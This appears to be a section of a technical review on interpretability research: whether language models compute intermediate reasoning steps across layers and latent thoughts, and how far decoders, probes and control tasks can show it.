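If models generally worked through a problem one layer after another, they should use later layers for longer problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and found no sign of it.

In one study, researchers skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems and measured how much the contributions of the remaining layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half altered much of what came after it. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction of the next word, but had little effect on the layers above and almost none on later positions. The researchers concluded that the upper half mainly refines that prediction and doesn't compute results for later use.

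They also summarized how deep the important layers are in a depth score,

d = Σ ℓ e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ),

where e(ℓ) is the average effect of skipping layer ℓ at earlier positions on the computation at later ones. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and equally, d would be 15. The score didn't rise with the number of hops on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, or with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each level had only 20 examples, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

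In a third test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector at one word and one layer with an average vector to erase the information there. On a simple multi-step sum, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. Llama didn't appear to use the last number later than the others, as a model computing the sum step by step could.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They located the layer where the model switches from mostly erasing features to strengthening existing ones. In all but one case, this switch came between 56% and 75% of the way up the model. It came no later in models trained to write long chains of thought. In the four instruction-tuned models, the switch came slightly later on GSM8K than on a test of everyday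 language, but no later on the much harder AIME competition problems than on GSM8K.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their other measures are less stable. One of them, based on the logit lens, puts the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at layer 20 on everyday language, layer 24 on AIME and layer 1 on GSM8K.

Decoding longer chains of facts gives more direct evidence against treating the order of layers as the order of reasoning steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B and GPT-J had answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama, the final answer became decodable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became decodable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6. At the last word, the order was completely reversed, with the answer followed by the third bridge at layer 6.1, the second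 at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

The inversion is much weaker in GPT-J. On three-hop questions, the answer came only 0.2 layers before the second bridge, and on four-hop questions it came, on average, after all three bridges at the subject. Neither model showed an inversion between the two positions on two-hop questions, which fits the results of Biran and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in higher layers selects among them. The early answer may instead be a guess. Liu and colleagues required a model to answer every hop correctly, but it could still have guessed some answers from the wording of the question. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that lower layers often promote common words as provisional predictions, which higher layers then replace. If the answer is a common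 word, such a guess would look like an answer computed very early.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in tasks and measurements. GSM8K and MATH come with worked solutions, so a model processing those solutions can read earlier results from the text and doesn't need a chain of hidden steps in any one pass, however hard the problem is. The arithmetic prompt given to Opus 4.5 doesn't include a worked solution.

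The depth score also counts only effects on later positions. In the arithmetic prompt, 21 leads to 42 and then to 49 at the last position, where the model immediately produces its answer. A score of this kind would miss that chain. Csordás and colleagues also measured effects at the same position, but they measured changes in the size and direction of whole vectors. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the concepts visible to the Jacobian lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in those vectors. A step from 21 to 42 could therefore change the answer without affecting such a measurement much.

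The erasure test can also miss later computation. A model can collect all its numbers at the last position by the middle of the network, then combine them there one at a time. Erasing the original words after that point would change nothing, even though the model was still calculating.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results, but the patching results for Opus 4.5 contradict this as a general claim. On the same sum, Sonnet 4.5 appears to draw strongly on the 7 in its late layers, whereas Llama 3.1 8B seems to have finished using all the numbers by its middle layers. The models may differ. Csordás and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while fine-tuning Llama on mathematics mostly failed to produce this pattern. The architecture evidently allows a model to use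 its layers step by step, and training determines whether the model learns to do so.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also found that predictions of grammatical words settle in earlier layers than predictions that require factual recall or reasoning. This finding is about when a prediction becomes stable, and a difficult prediction can take many layers to settle without passing through a series of intermediate results.

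The evidence best supports the view that models can compute intermediate values in order from earlier to later layers, and that at least one large model does so on a sum it is unlikely to have memorized. Depth is generally a poor guide to the number of steps, especially for factual questions, where a model may recall the answer without working through the intermediate steps.

### Why the first readable layer is not a timestamp

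Suppose a model first forms a value at layer c, and a decoder first recovers it at layer r. If the decoder only translates what is in the vector, then

c ≤ r.

The first readable layer is then the latest point at which the value could have formed. The delay r − c depends on the decoder and can differ between values. For example, a model might form 21 at layer 5 and 42 at layer 6. If the lens has a delay of four layers for 21 and one layer for 42, the map will show 42 at layer 7 and 21 at layer 9, reversing the order in which the model computed them.

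*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the delay in an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B. The study gave the model sums such as 306 + 136 and applied the logit lens at the last position after each attention and feed-forward step. When an operand ranked first after an attention step, it did so at around layer 21 on average. But swapping attention outputs between two sums had its main effect at layers 12 to 19, which suggests that information about the operands arrived before the lens showed it.

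In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever ranked first. The model needs both to get the right sum, so the other must have been present in a form the lens didn't rank first. Correct results appeared around layers 35 to 40 for large sums and as early as layer 26 for small ones. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may solve easy sums differently. Small numbers may also become readable sooner because they are more common in text.

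The layer at which a value first counts as readable also depends on the cut-off. Requiring the value to be the top-ranked token gives a later layer than accepting it anywhere in the top 100, and nothing about the model itself makes either cut-off the right one. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the 21 in Sonnet 4.5, they grouped it with near misses such as 26, 29 and the word fragment "twent", which can appear a few layers before the right number, while its representation is still forming.

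The bound fails if the decoder does some of the computation. Patchscopes may do this, because it sends the vector through the model's own layers again. A vector that encodes Lennon and the request for a spouse might turn into "Yoko Ono" only during decoding. The answer could then be decoded from an earlier layer than the one where the original pass computes it, so r would be smaller than c. Liu and colleagues used the same Patchscopes set-up as Biran and colleagues, so this could explain part of their inversion.

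The same uncertainty affects the boundary at layer 38. In the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, Patchscopes recovered the bridge between 14% and 34% of the way up. That range is within the band where the Jacobian lens finds nothing meaningful in Claude. The comparison is indirect because the models and questions differ, but either Patchscopes completes the first hop itself, or lower layers can contain intermediate values that the Jacobian lens would miss.

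Even a perfect decoder would show only the layer at which a value appears at the position being decoded. The curve for the 21 in Opus 4.5 is for the last position, after the equals sign. Both the 4 and the 17 come before the closing bracket, so the model could have added them at the bracket in a much lower layer and used attention to move the result to the last position. In that case, layer 71 would be where the 21 became prominent at the last position, well after the addition.

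## What decoding every layer shows in models trained to reason in latent vectors

In a latent reasoning model, the location of an intermediate value is defined by both a layer and a latent position. Decoding at only one layer or one position, or averaging over either, can't show where the value first appears. Few researchers have recorded both. Liang and Pan came closest, using a model so small that they could intervene at every combination of layer and position.

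### A three-layer model with known intermediate values

Liang and Pan trained a CODI model with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent positions. Its task was chains of arithmetic modulo 50, which keeps only the remainder after division by 50. Each problem lists numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first state s₁ is x₁, and every later state is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ xₜ + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the middle state is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. The model could also reach 21 without computing the 5, since 6 × (9 × 4) + 4 + 1 = 221 leaves the same remainder. Finding the 5 in its vectors is therefore evidence about how it computed the answer.

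The logit lens decodes the middle state at all six latent positions, with mean probabilities from 0.359 to 0.709. Each mean is taken over layers as well as test problems, so it doesn't show how the probability varies from layer to layer. A mean of 0.5 could come from a probability of 0.5 in every layer, or from 1 in the upper half of the layers and 0 in the lower half.

Linear probes recover the missing coordinate. Liang and Pan trained a separate probe for each position at four depths, before the first layer and after each of the three layers. Each probe picked one of 50 values, so chance accuracy was 2%. The middle state became decodable after the second layer at the opening marker and stayed decodable across the latent positions, with accuracy close to 100%. The model therefore seems to represent the 5 before it receives its first latent thought. However, the middle state depends on only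 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible input pairs, and the probes drew on about 5,000 problems. Most pairs in the test set had probably occurred in training, so a probe could have memorized some of them.

Interventions don't have this weakness, and Liang and Pan ran three kinds. In the first, they changed x₂ so that the model answered wrongly, then patched in one vector from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. In the second, they swapped vectors between two problems with the same x₃ but different middle states. If the vector comes from a problem with middle state 7, the model should answer the example above with 7 × 4 + 1 = 29. In the third, they blocked the answer marker, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the opening marker, all six latent positions and the closing marker. Accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems the model had solved. They then reopened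 one position at a time.

| Position | Accuracy restored by patching | Swaps that gave the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Up to 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent 1 | About 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent 2 | About 70%, in the lower layers | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent 3 | 0% | Not given; about half of answers changed | 94% |
| Latent 4 | 0% | Not given | 80% |
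| Latent 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The columns seem inconsistent. Patching works only at the opening marker, where it works best, and at the first two latent positions. But any one of the first four latent positions is enough when the rest are blocked, while the opening marker is nearly useless as the only open source.

These results fit a model that computes the 5 at the opening marker and then copies it into the latent positions, where the answer marker reads it. When x₂ is wrong, every position holds a wrong state. Correcting the opening marker also corrects the later positions that draw on it, while correcting latent 3 leaves wrong copies at latents 1 and 2, which the answer marker can still read. In the blocking experiment, every copy is right, so one is enough. This explanation is an inference from the three results. If it is right, changing x₂, patching latent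 3 and blocking the answer marker from the other positions in the table should return accuracy to near 94%.

The last two latent positions matter less than the lens readings suggest. The lens can decode the middle state there, but swapping the vectors at these positions almost never produces the other problem's answer. The 47% and 28% in the last column may also overstate how much these positions normally matter, because blocking the other positions pushes attention onto the one that remains.

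### Longer chains and prime numbers

On chains of three steps, the first intermediate state can be decoded early in the latent positions and the second near the closing marker. Patching gives evidence of the same order. After a change to x₁ or x₂, patching the early latent positions restores much of the accuracy, but after a change to x₃, patching the closing marker restores the most. Most training runs showed this pattern, but in some only the second state could be decoded.

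On chains of four or more steps, usually only the last intermediate state is decodable, and sometimes the last two, in order. On a seven-step chain, the sixth state appears at earlier latent positions than the seventh, which is the last before the answer. The same partial trace appeared on chains of 31 steps. Giving the model from one to 20 latent positions, or two to seven layers, did not reliably make the earlier states decodable.

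Liang and Pan also decoded the question's own positions and did not find the missing states there either. These positions were worth checking because an ordinary three-layer transformer trained only on answers did form its states there, each at the position of the next input number, though this trace disappeared in a five-layer version.

Liang and Pan explain the collapse by how much a problem's answer depends on earlier inputs. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible states become five, and most of what came before no longer matters. In general, if the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus is d, multiplication merges states in groups of d. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor greater than 1 with 50. The answer to a long chain therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs, and a model can do fairly well by tracking only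 those.

With a prime modulus, no multiplier merges states, so every early input keeps its influence. On chains of up to 32 numbers, CODI scored 91% with a modulus of 48 and 44% with 50, but 8% to 9% with the primes 41, 43 and 47. The last intermediate state also stopped being decodable. A model that writes out its states scored 100% with 41 and 91% with 47, but 29% with 43.

CODI scored only 17% with modulus 46, which supports the explanation even though 46 isn't prime. Because 46 is 2 × 23, only multiplying by 23, one of the 45 possible multipliers, erases the information in the remainder modulo 23. Arithmetic modulo 46 therefore preserves nearly as much information about earlier steps as arithmetic modulo a prime.

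A model that gets nine problems in ten wrong has probably not learned the calculation, so the blank maps for prime moduli can't show whether a successful model would need to keep every state in readable form. The long chains with composite moduli are better evidence that a model can succeed with a partial trace, because the probes used only problems the model had solved.

To check that modular arithmetic wasn't responsible, Liang and Pan replaced it with eight fixed lookup tables over 50 states and varied how many tables merged states. On five-step chains, all the intermediate states were decodable when every table merged states, only the late ones when some did, and none when no table did. Chains of two to four steps left a full trace even when no table merged states. The length at which the trace breaks down therefore depends on the task, so four steps isn't a general limit for CODI.

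### Huginn, where readability changes from layer to layer

Huginn, the model that repeats a block of four core layers, has no latent positions. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it for 16 rounds, so each token passed through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. They decoded every layer at the last position of the prompt, so their map covers every layer and round, but only one position. They instructed Huginn to answer problems of the form (9 + 8) × 2 immediately, and it got 19% of them right.

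They used two decoders. One was the logit lens, and the other, the Coda lens, first passes the vector through Huginn's two closing layers, which its developers call the coda:

softmax(W norm(C(norm(s)))).

Here s is the vector and C stands for the closing layers. The two decoders gave nearly opposite results for the same vectors.

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mostly numbers, such as 5, 3 and 1 | General words, such as "answer" and "clarification" |
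| Fourth | Unrelated words, such as "unity" and "friendships" | Numbers, such as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 |

In an ordinary model, the logit lens usually shows a rough guess that later layers refine. In Huginn, the rank of the final answer swings up and down with every round, because the logit lens can't decode the fourth layer, which is the layer the Coda lens decodes most clearly. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer differs because its output goes to both the next round and the closing layers. The Coda lens has an advantage there because the closing layers received only the fourth layer's output in training. Someone who used one lens on every layer could mistake these swings for numbers that the model repeatedly computes and discards.

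Lu and colleagues looked for ordered steps at the most readable layer for each lens, which was the third for the logit lens and the fourth for the Coda lens. They used 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If a model solves 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, the 6 should rise in the rankings before the 7. Instead, both results rose in the first few rounds, and the final one generally ranked higher. Around the sixth round, the two swapped ranks in most problems. This might mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they did not test this.

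This is weak evidence against ordered steps. Lu and colleagues compared the 6 with the word "the", which shows only that numbers rise in an arithmetic problem. Comparing the 6 with an unrelated digit would have shown how much of the rise was specific to it. Averaging ranks over 67 problems would also blur the order if the steps occur in different rounds for different problems. A model might also form the 6 at an earlier position, when it reads the 3, and then pass it to the position they decoded. They acknowledge that latent steps may exist in a form their tools miss.

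Accuracy also suggests that the extra rounds contribute little on harder problems. When Huginn answered GSM8K questions without writing steps, increasing the rounds from four to 32 raised its score only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further rounds did not help. When it wrote out steps, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strict the answer matching was.

BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project by one researcher, reports more favourable results. On the sum 732 + 359 = 1091, the Coda lens showed the third digit of the answer changing from an incorrect 0 to the correct 9 between rounds 22 and 23 of 32, after which the probability of 9 kept growing. The model would have written the wrong digit if it had stopped after 16 rounds, as it did in Lu and colleagues' runs. On a true-or-false logic question, the decoded answer also settled on the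 correct one over successive rounds.

The two results are compatible because the 9 is part of the final answer, so its appearance shows that later rounds can correct an output, but not which step corrected it. A missing carry would not explain the 0 that the lens showed, since 3 + 5 without the carry is 8. The project covered only a few prompts. It also found the plain logit lens uninterpretable, which fits the behaviour of the fourth layer in the table.

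### Do mixed thoughts stay mixed?

One hope for latent reasoning is that a single vector could hold several candidate next steps at once, which is called superposition. Decoding only the final layer can miss this, because a model might represent several candidates in its middle layers and narrow them to one just before the final layer.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) first tested models with no latent training. They used Soft Thinking, which feeds a probability-weighted mixture of word vectors back into the model. Every fifty steps, they ran the model twice, once with the mixture and once with only its most likely word, and applied the logit lens at five evenly spaced layers.

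In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, the two runs soon became almost indistinguishable. The KL divergence between their decoded predictions never exceeded about 0.1, and it fell to about 0.0001 in the middle layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model collapses the mixture to one reading within the first few layers. However, they sampled only after layers 0, 16, 32, 48 and 63, counting from 0, so they can only locate the change to within about 16 layers.

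The mixtures also had little room to collapse, since their average entropy was only 0.18 nats, about that of a 96-to-4 split between two words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal weights on three, ten or 15 words, and the vectors still came close to the single-word version by the middle layers. But mixing did have some effect. With three equally weighted words, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 94.0%, compared with 97.1% for ordinary text, and the solutions were about a quarter longer, possibly because differences too small to notice at one step add up over thousands of steps.

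"Collapse" here means that the mixture stops making a difference. It doesn't mean that the model has settled on its next word, because in both runs the decoded predictions stayed spread over many words until near the top layer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1B, the narrowing near the top developed gradually during training and was absent when the weights were random, so models seem to learn it from predicting text.

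The tests of trained latent reasoning used Coconut and the logic task ProsQA, whose questions give a network of made-up categories ("every dax is a wug") and ask which of two categories a character belongs to. In models that started from ordinary pretrained ones, the final answer dominated the readings from the first latent position onwards, and the intermediate categories did not show up. Removing all the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the logit lens gave confident readings in every layer at the latent positions, but at written steps its readings were spread out until layer 8 or 9.

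That early confidence is probably carried over from the previous position. In GPT-2, a fed-back vector still decodes to the same answer at the next position, before the first layer has processed it. A layer-by-position map shows this, but someone who saw only the final layers might think that the model had worked out the same answer several times.

In small models trained from scratch, by contrast, the correct next category was the most probable at intermediate latent positions, but the other categories one step away kept a substantial share of the probability. Removing the latent thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. An earlier version of the work, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only pretrained models and found no superposition.

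Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because the from-scratch models were also trained differently. With i latent thoughts, they had to predict the ith category on the path. This directly rewards each thought for representing an intermediate step, which the usual Coconut training doesn't do. Training a pretrained GPT-2 this way would show which of the two changes matters.

### Mapping latent thoughts back to written steps

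Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are more optimistic about what latent thoughts contain. Using only the final layer, they compared latent thoughts with the vectors a model produces at the end of each written step. Because no one knows which latent thought belongs to which step, they assigned a small block of neighbouring thoughts to each step and averaged the block. Their method therefore can't distinguish between layers, and it locates each step only roughly in the sequence of latent thoughts.

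Chang and colleagues trained a linear map from the averaged thoughts to the vectors for the written steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. Decoding the averaged thoughts directly with the output matrix gave a top-token accuracy of 0.38 against the words of the corresponding step. They conclude that latent thoughts are compressed but faithful versions of written reasoning.

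A successful map supports a weaker conclusion. Both vectors come from the same question, so a map could match them using information from the question, or features that all second steps share, even if the thought doesn't contain that step's result. Comparing each thought with the same step from a similar problem would test this, whereas the unmapped thoughts are an easy baseline to beat. The same caution applies to the blank-token control of Aswal and colleagues.

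Their interventions suggest that the answers depended only modestly on the thoughts. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first reduced this to 8.7%. That small difference is weak support for the claim that early thoughts are critical. Replacing the whole latent sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95%. Small targeted edits had more effect, up to 24.1%, but the most effective kind adjusted a thought in whatever direction made the correct answer more likely. This shows that a thought can influence the answer, but not what the thought normally represents.

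Fitting the same map to each layer would be a natural extension. If the vector for "3 + 5 = 8" could be recovered from layer 4 of a latent position but not from its top layer, averaging final-layer vectors would miss it.

### The Jacobian lens on latent thoughts

Two papers from July 2026 apply the Jacobian lens to latent reasoning, in very different ways. The chess study *The Weight of Silence* uses it to read existing thoughts. Its model is built on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, and was trained, as in Coconut, to replace the first two sections of a written analysis with four latent thoughts. The model writes the other three sections and the move as text.

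The lens was fitted to this model and first tested on written chess analysis to find the layers where it works. At layer 28, it recovered the piece the model was about to name in roughly 94% of cases, while the logit lens recovered almost none. From layer 34, both lenses worked. But at the latent positions, layers 26 to 29 gave largely incoherent words, which were much the same for every board.

Each of the four latent vectors was also nearly the same from board to board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Within one board, the four vectors differed from each other, with similarities of 0.31 to 0.64. The model had apparently learned a fixed sequence of four vectors. Replacing all four with a single average vector left the share of legal moves unchanged, at 48% before reinforcement learning and 58% after.

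The trial on written text makes it unlikely that the lens was broken, but the lens may still fail at latent positions, where the model isn't about to write a word. A similarity of 0.99 also doesn't rule out that the vectors carry information about the board. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity still differ by about 14% of their length, and a probe might find the position of a piece in that difference. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence that the fed-back content hardly matters for legal moves, but it may be weak evidence about arithmetic, because this model can still analyse the board in the text that follows.

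*J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to build latent thoughts that can be read from the start. At a chosen upper layer, the method describes the model's vector at each of several extra positions as a weighted sum of the lens's word directions, with no negative weights, and keeps only the weights. At a lower layer, it rebuilds a vector from the same weights using that layer's own directions, and the model computes upwards again. For example, a weight of 0.7 on "8" at the upper layer becomes 0.7 times the direction for "8" at the lower layer.

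The model computes the prompt's vectors once and reuses them in each cycle, so each cycle passes only the weights to the next. Coconut and CODI also pass information through attention, and a record of the fed-back vectors doesn't include that information. J-CoT had no training of its own, yet on every benchmark it matched or beat the best latent method that Wu and colleagues compared it with.

Even a complete record of the weights wouldn't fully account for the reasoning. The model computes with its full vectors between the two layers, so it could turn a 3 and a 5 into 16 in one cycle without passing on the intermediate result, 8. Wu and colleagues also don't require the word attached to a weight to describe what the model uses that weight for.

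### What the layers added

The table compares what these experiments gained from reading several layers with what their authors could have learned from one reading per position.

| Work | Coordinates resolved | Added by reading several layers | Available from positions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Pan | Layer and position with probes and patching; position only with the lens | The middle state is present after layer 2 at the opening marker | The middle state is readable throughout the latent stretch |
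| Lu and colleagues | Layer and round, at one position | Readability depends on the core layer and the decoder | The predicted answer |
| BlueDot Impact | Round, at each position of the answer | A digit is corrected between rounds 22 and 23 | The corrected digit |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Five layers for mixtures; mainly position for Coconut | Mixtures become almost the same as single words by the middle layers | Coconut's final answer dominates from the first thought |
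| Chang and colleagues | Blocks of positions | Nothing, as they used only the final layer | A rough match with written steps |
| *The Weight of Silence* | A band of layers at four positions | The middle layers show no readable board-specific content | The thoughts barely vary between boards |

Decoding every layer made the most difference in Liang and Pan's experiments, where it changed what the six latent positions appeared to do. The probes and patches suggest that the model computes the 5 in the first two layers at the opening marker and uses the latent positions mainly to pass the result on. Decoding only the latent positions would have suggested that the model computes the 5 during its latent reasoning. A final-layer map that included the opening marker would probably have shown the 5 there too, but not that two layers were enough to compute it.

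Decoding several positions mattered as much as decoding every layer. The opening marker's layers alone would have shown the 5 forming, but not that the answer marker reads it from the latent positions instead. The work on Huginn decoded 68 layers at only one position, so it can't show whether an intermediate result came from another position. For models built from ordinary pretrained ones, the closest thing to a full map of arithmetic is still the one Cywinski and colleagues made of CODI with the logit lens.

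## When a value can be decoded but the model does not use it

A layer-by-position map can show an 8 in a dozen cells even if the model uses none of them to reach its answer. This can happen in at least four ways, which require different checks.

The decoder may calculate the value itself, since a linear probe can add operands that a vector stores separately. For example, a model could work out (3 + 5) × 2 by multiplying first and then adding 6 and 10, without ever computing 8. A probe that predicts the sum as w₁x + w₂y from the stored operands x and y can still learn to add from two training problems. The problems 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 3 = 7 give w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 and 4w₁ + 3w₂ = 7, and the only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1. Given a vector that stores 3 and 5, the probe then outputs 8. It will also add correctly on new problems, so testing it on them won't show whether the model computed the sum.

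The value may coincide with something else in the input. If every team in a data set starts with 3 members, the sum is 8 exactly when there are 5 recruits. A probe trained on the sums can then succeed by recognising the number of recruits, and no score on this data would show which of the two it recognises.

The model may hold the value where no later layer reads it. Suppose a vector has two entries, (8, 16), and every later layer gives the first entry zero weight. The answer is 0 × 8 + 1 × 16 = 16, and changing the 8 to a 9 does not affect it. The model may well have needed the 8 earlier to produce the 16, and the 8 can remain readable in the residual stream long after its last use.

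Finally, the model may hold several copies of the value. Suppose three positions each hold an 8, and a later head averages them, rounds the result and doubles it. Changing one copy to 9 gives an average of 8.33, which still rounds to 8, so the answer stays at 16. Changing all three to 9 gives 18. Testing one copy at a time would suggest that the model uses none of them, although its answer depends on them together. Liang and Pan's small CODI model behaved much like this, since it could answer from any one of four latent positions.

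### Control tasks and selectivity

These worries are older than latent reasoning. They come from research on grammar, where probes reached such high accuracy that researchers began to ask how much of it was the probe's own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "ran" might always have label 17. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as

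selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it learns a meaningless task nearly as well as the real one. Its 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, although the linear probe also memorises a lot.

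Ranking layers by selectivity instead of probe accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. An arithmetic map could mislead in the same way. If the operands are especially easy to decode from the lower layers, a probe could memorise which operands go with which sum, and the 8 would seem to appear earlier than it does.

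A control task can show that a probe memorised its labels, but not that the probe did the addition itself. The probe that learned w₁ = w₂ = 1 has only two weights, so it could not memorise random labels for the 81 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9. It would get a high selectivity score, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum. A better check here is to train a second probe on a combination the problem doesn't require, such as twice the first number plus the second. If, when the inputs are 3 and 5, the second probe decodes 11 as easily as the first decodes 8, then decoding 8 is no evidence that the model added the two numbers.

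The control has other limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that random labels suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. The intermediate values in a word problem also depend on more than one word.

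*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in written reasoning. It trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would work when patched. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising how far along the chain a state is. One control tests for this shortcut by giving every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Probes score 0.5 by guessing and 1 if perfect, and selectivity, the gap between their scores on true and shuffled labels, averaged 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. The probes had therefore picked up more than position. Probes on latent thoughts need the same check when a value tends to appear at a fixed position, as it does in many CODI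 models.

A more basic problem with relying on decodability alone is that an unrestricted probe would find the 8 in the question's own word vectors, before the model had done anything. Belinkov notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between a value z and a vector h, I(z; h), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If h preserves the 3 and the 5, it determines their sum, so it contains all the information there is about the 8. Any claim that a layer "contains" an 8 therefore depends on how simple the decoder is. For this reason, some researchers score a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

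### Properties that make no difference to the task

Even a perfectly selective probe can decode a value that the model does not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the models for tense on other sentences. For one type of model, the probe was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% when the model was trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

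Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61% in both cases. Coconut and CODI models also start from pretrained word vectors, so some of what a decoder finds in their latent thoughts may come from GPT-2 or Llama rather than from learning to reason in vectors.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Smaller models kept less of this irrelevant information, apparently because they had less spare capacity to retain it.

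A direct way to test whether a model needs a property is to delete it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on BERT's vectors, then removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until none could do meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

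| Property removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, intact | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing it did not hurt performance. Removing the part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Removing grammatical relations (last row) also caused a large drop, but it took out 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage, which is why the control matters. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removal hurt, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

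Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information did the most damage to BERT's guesses of hidden words around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read it accurately only towards the last layers. A layer-by-position map of probe accuracy would therefore have directed readers to the wrong part of the network. Phrase boundaries mattered somewhat in the middle layers, which suggests that what a probe finds in the last layer is partly left over from computation in earlier layers. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and a property sometimes became readable again in later layers, so a removal that does no harm does not prove that the model never uses the property.

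### "Spanish" in four tasks

The removal experiments compare different properties, whereas *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* keeps the decoded concept the same and varies the task. The Jacobian lens read "Spanish" equally well in four tasks, but swapping that concept for another changed the answers in only two. A researcher could not have identified which two from the readings.

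The lens assigns each word a direction in the model's vectors. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of a vector lies along each word's direction, then exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, if a vector had an amount of 5 along "Spanish" and 1 along "French", it would have 1 and 5 after the swap.

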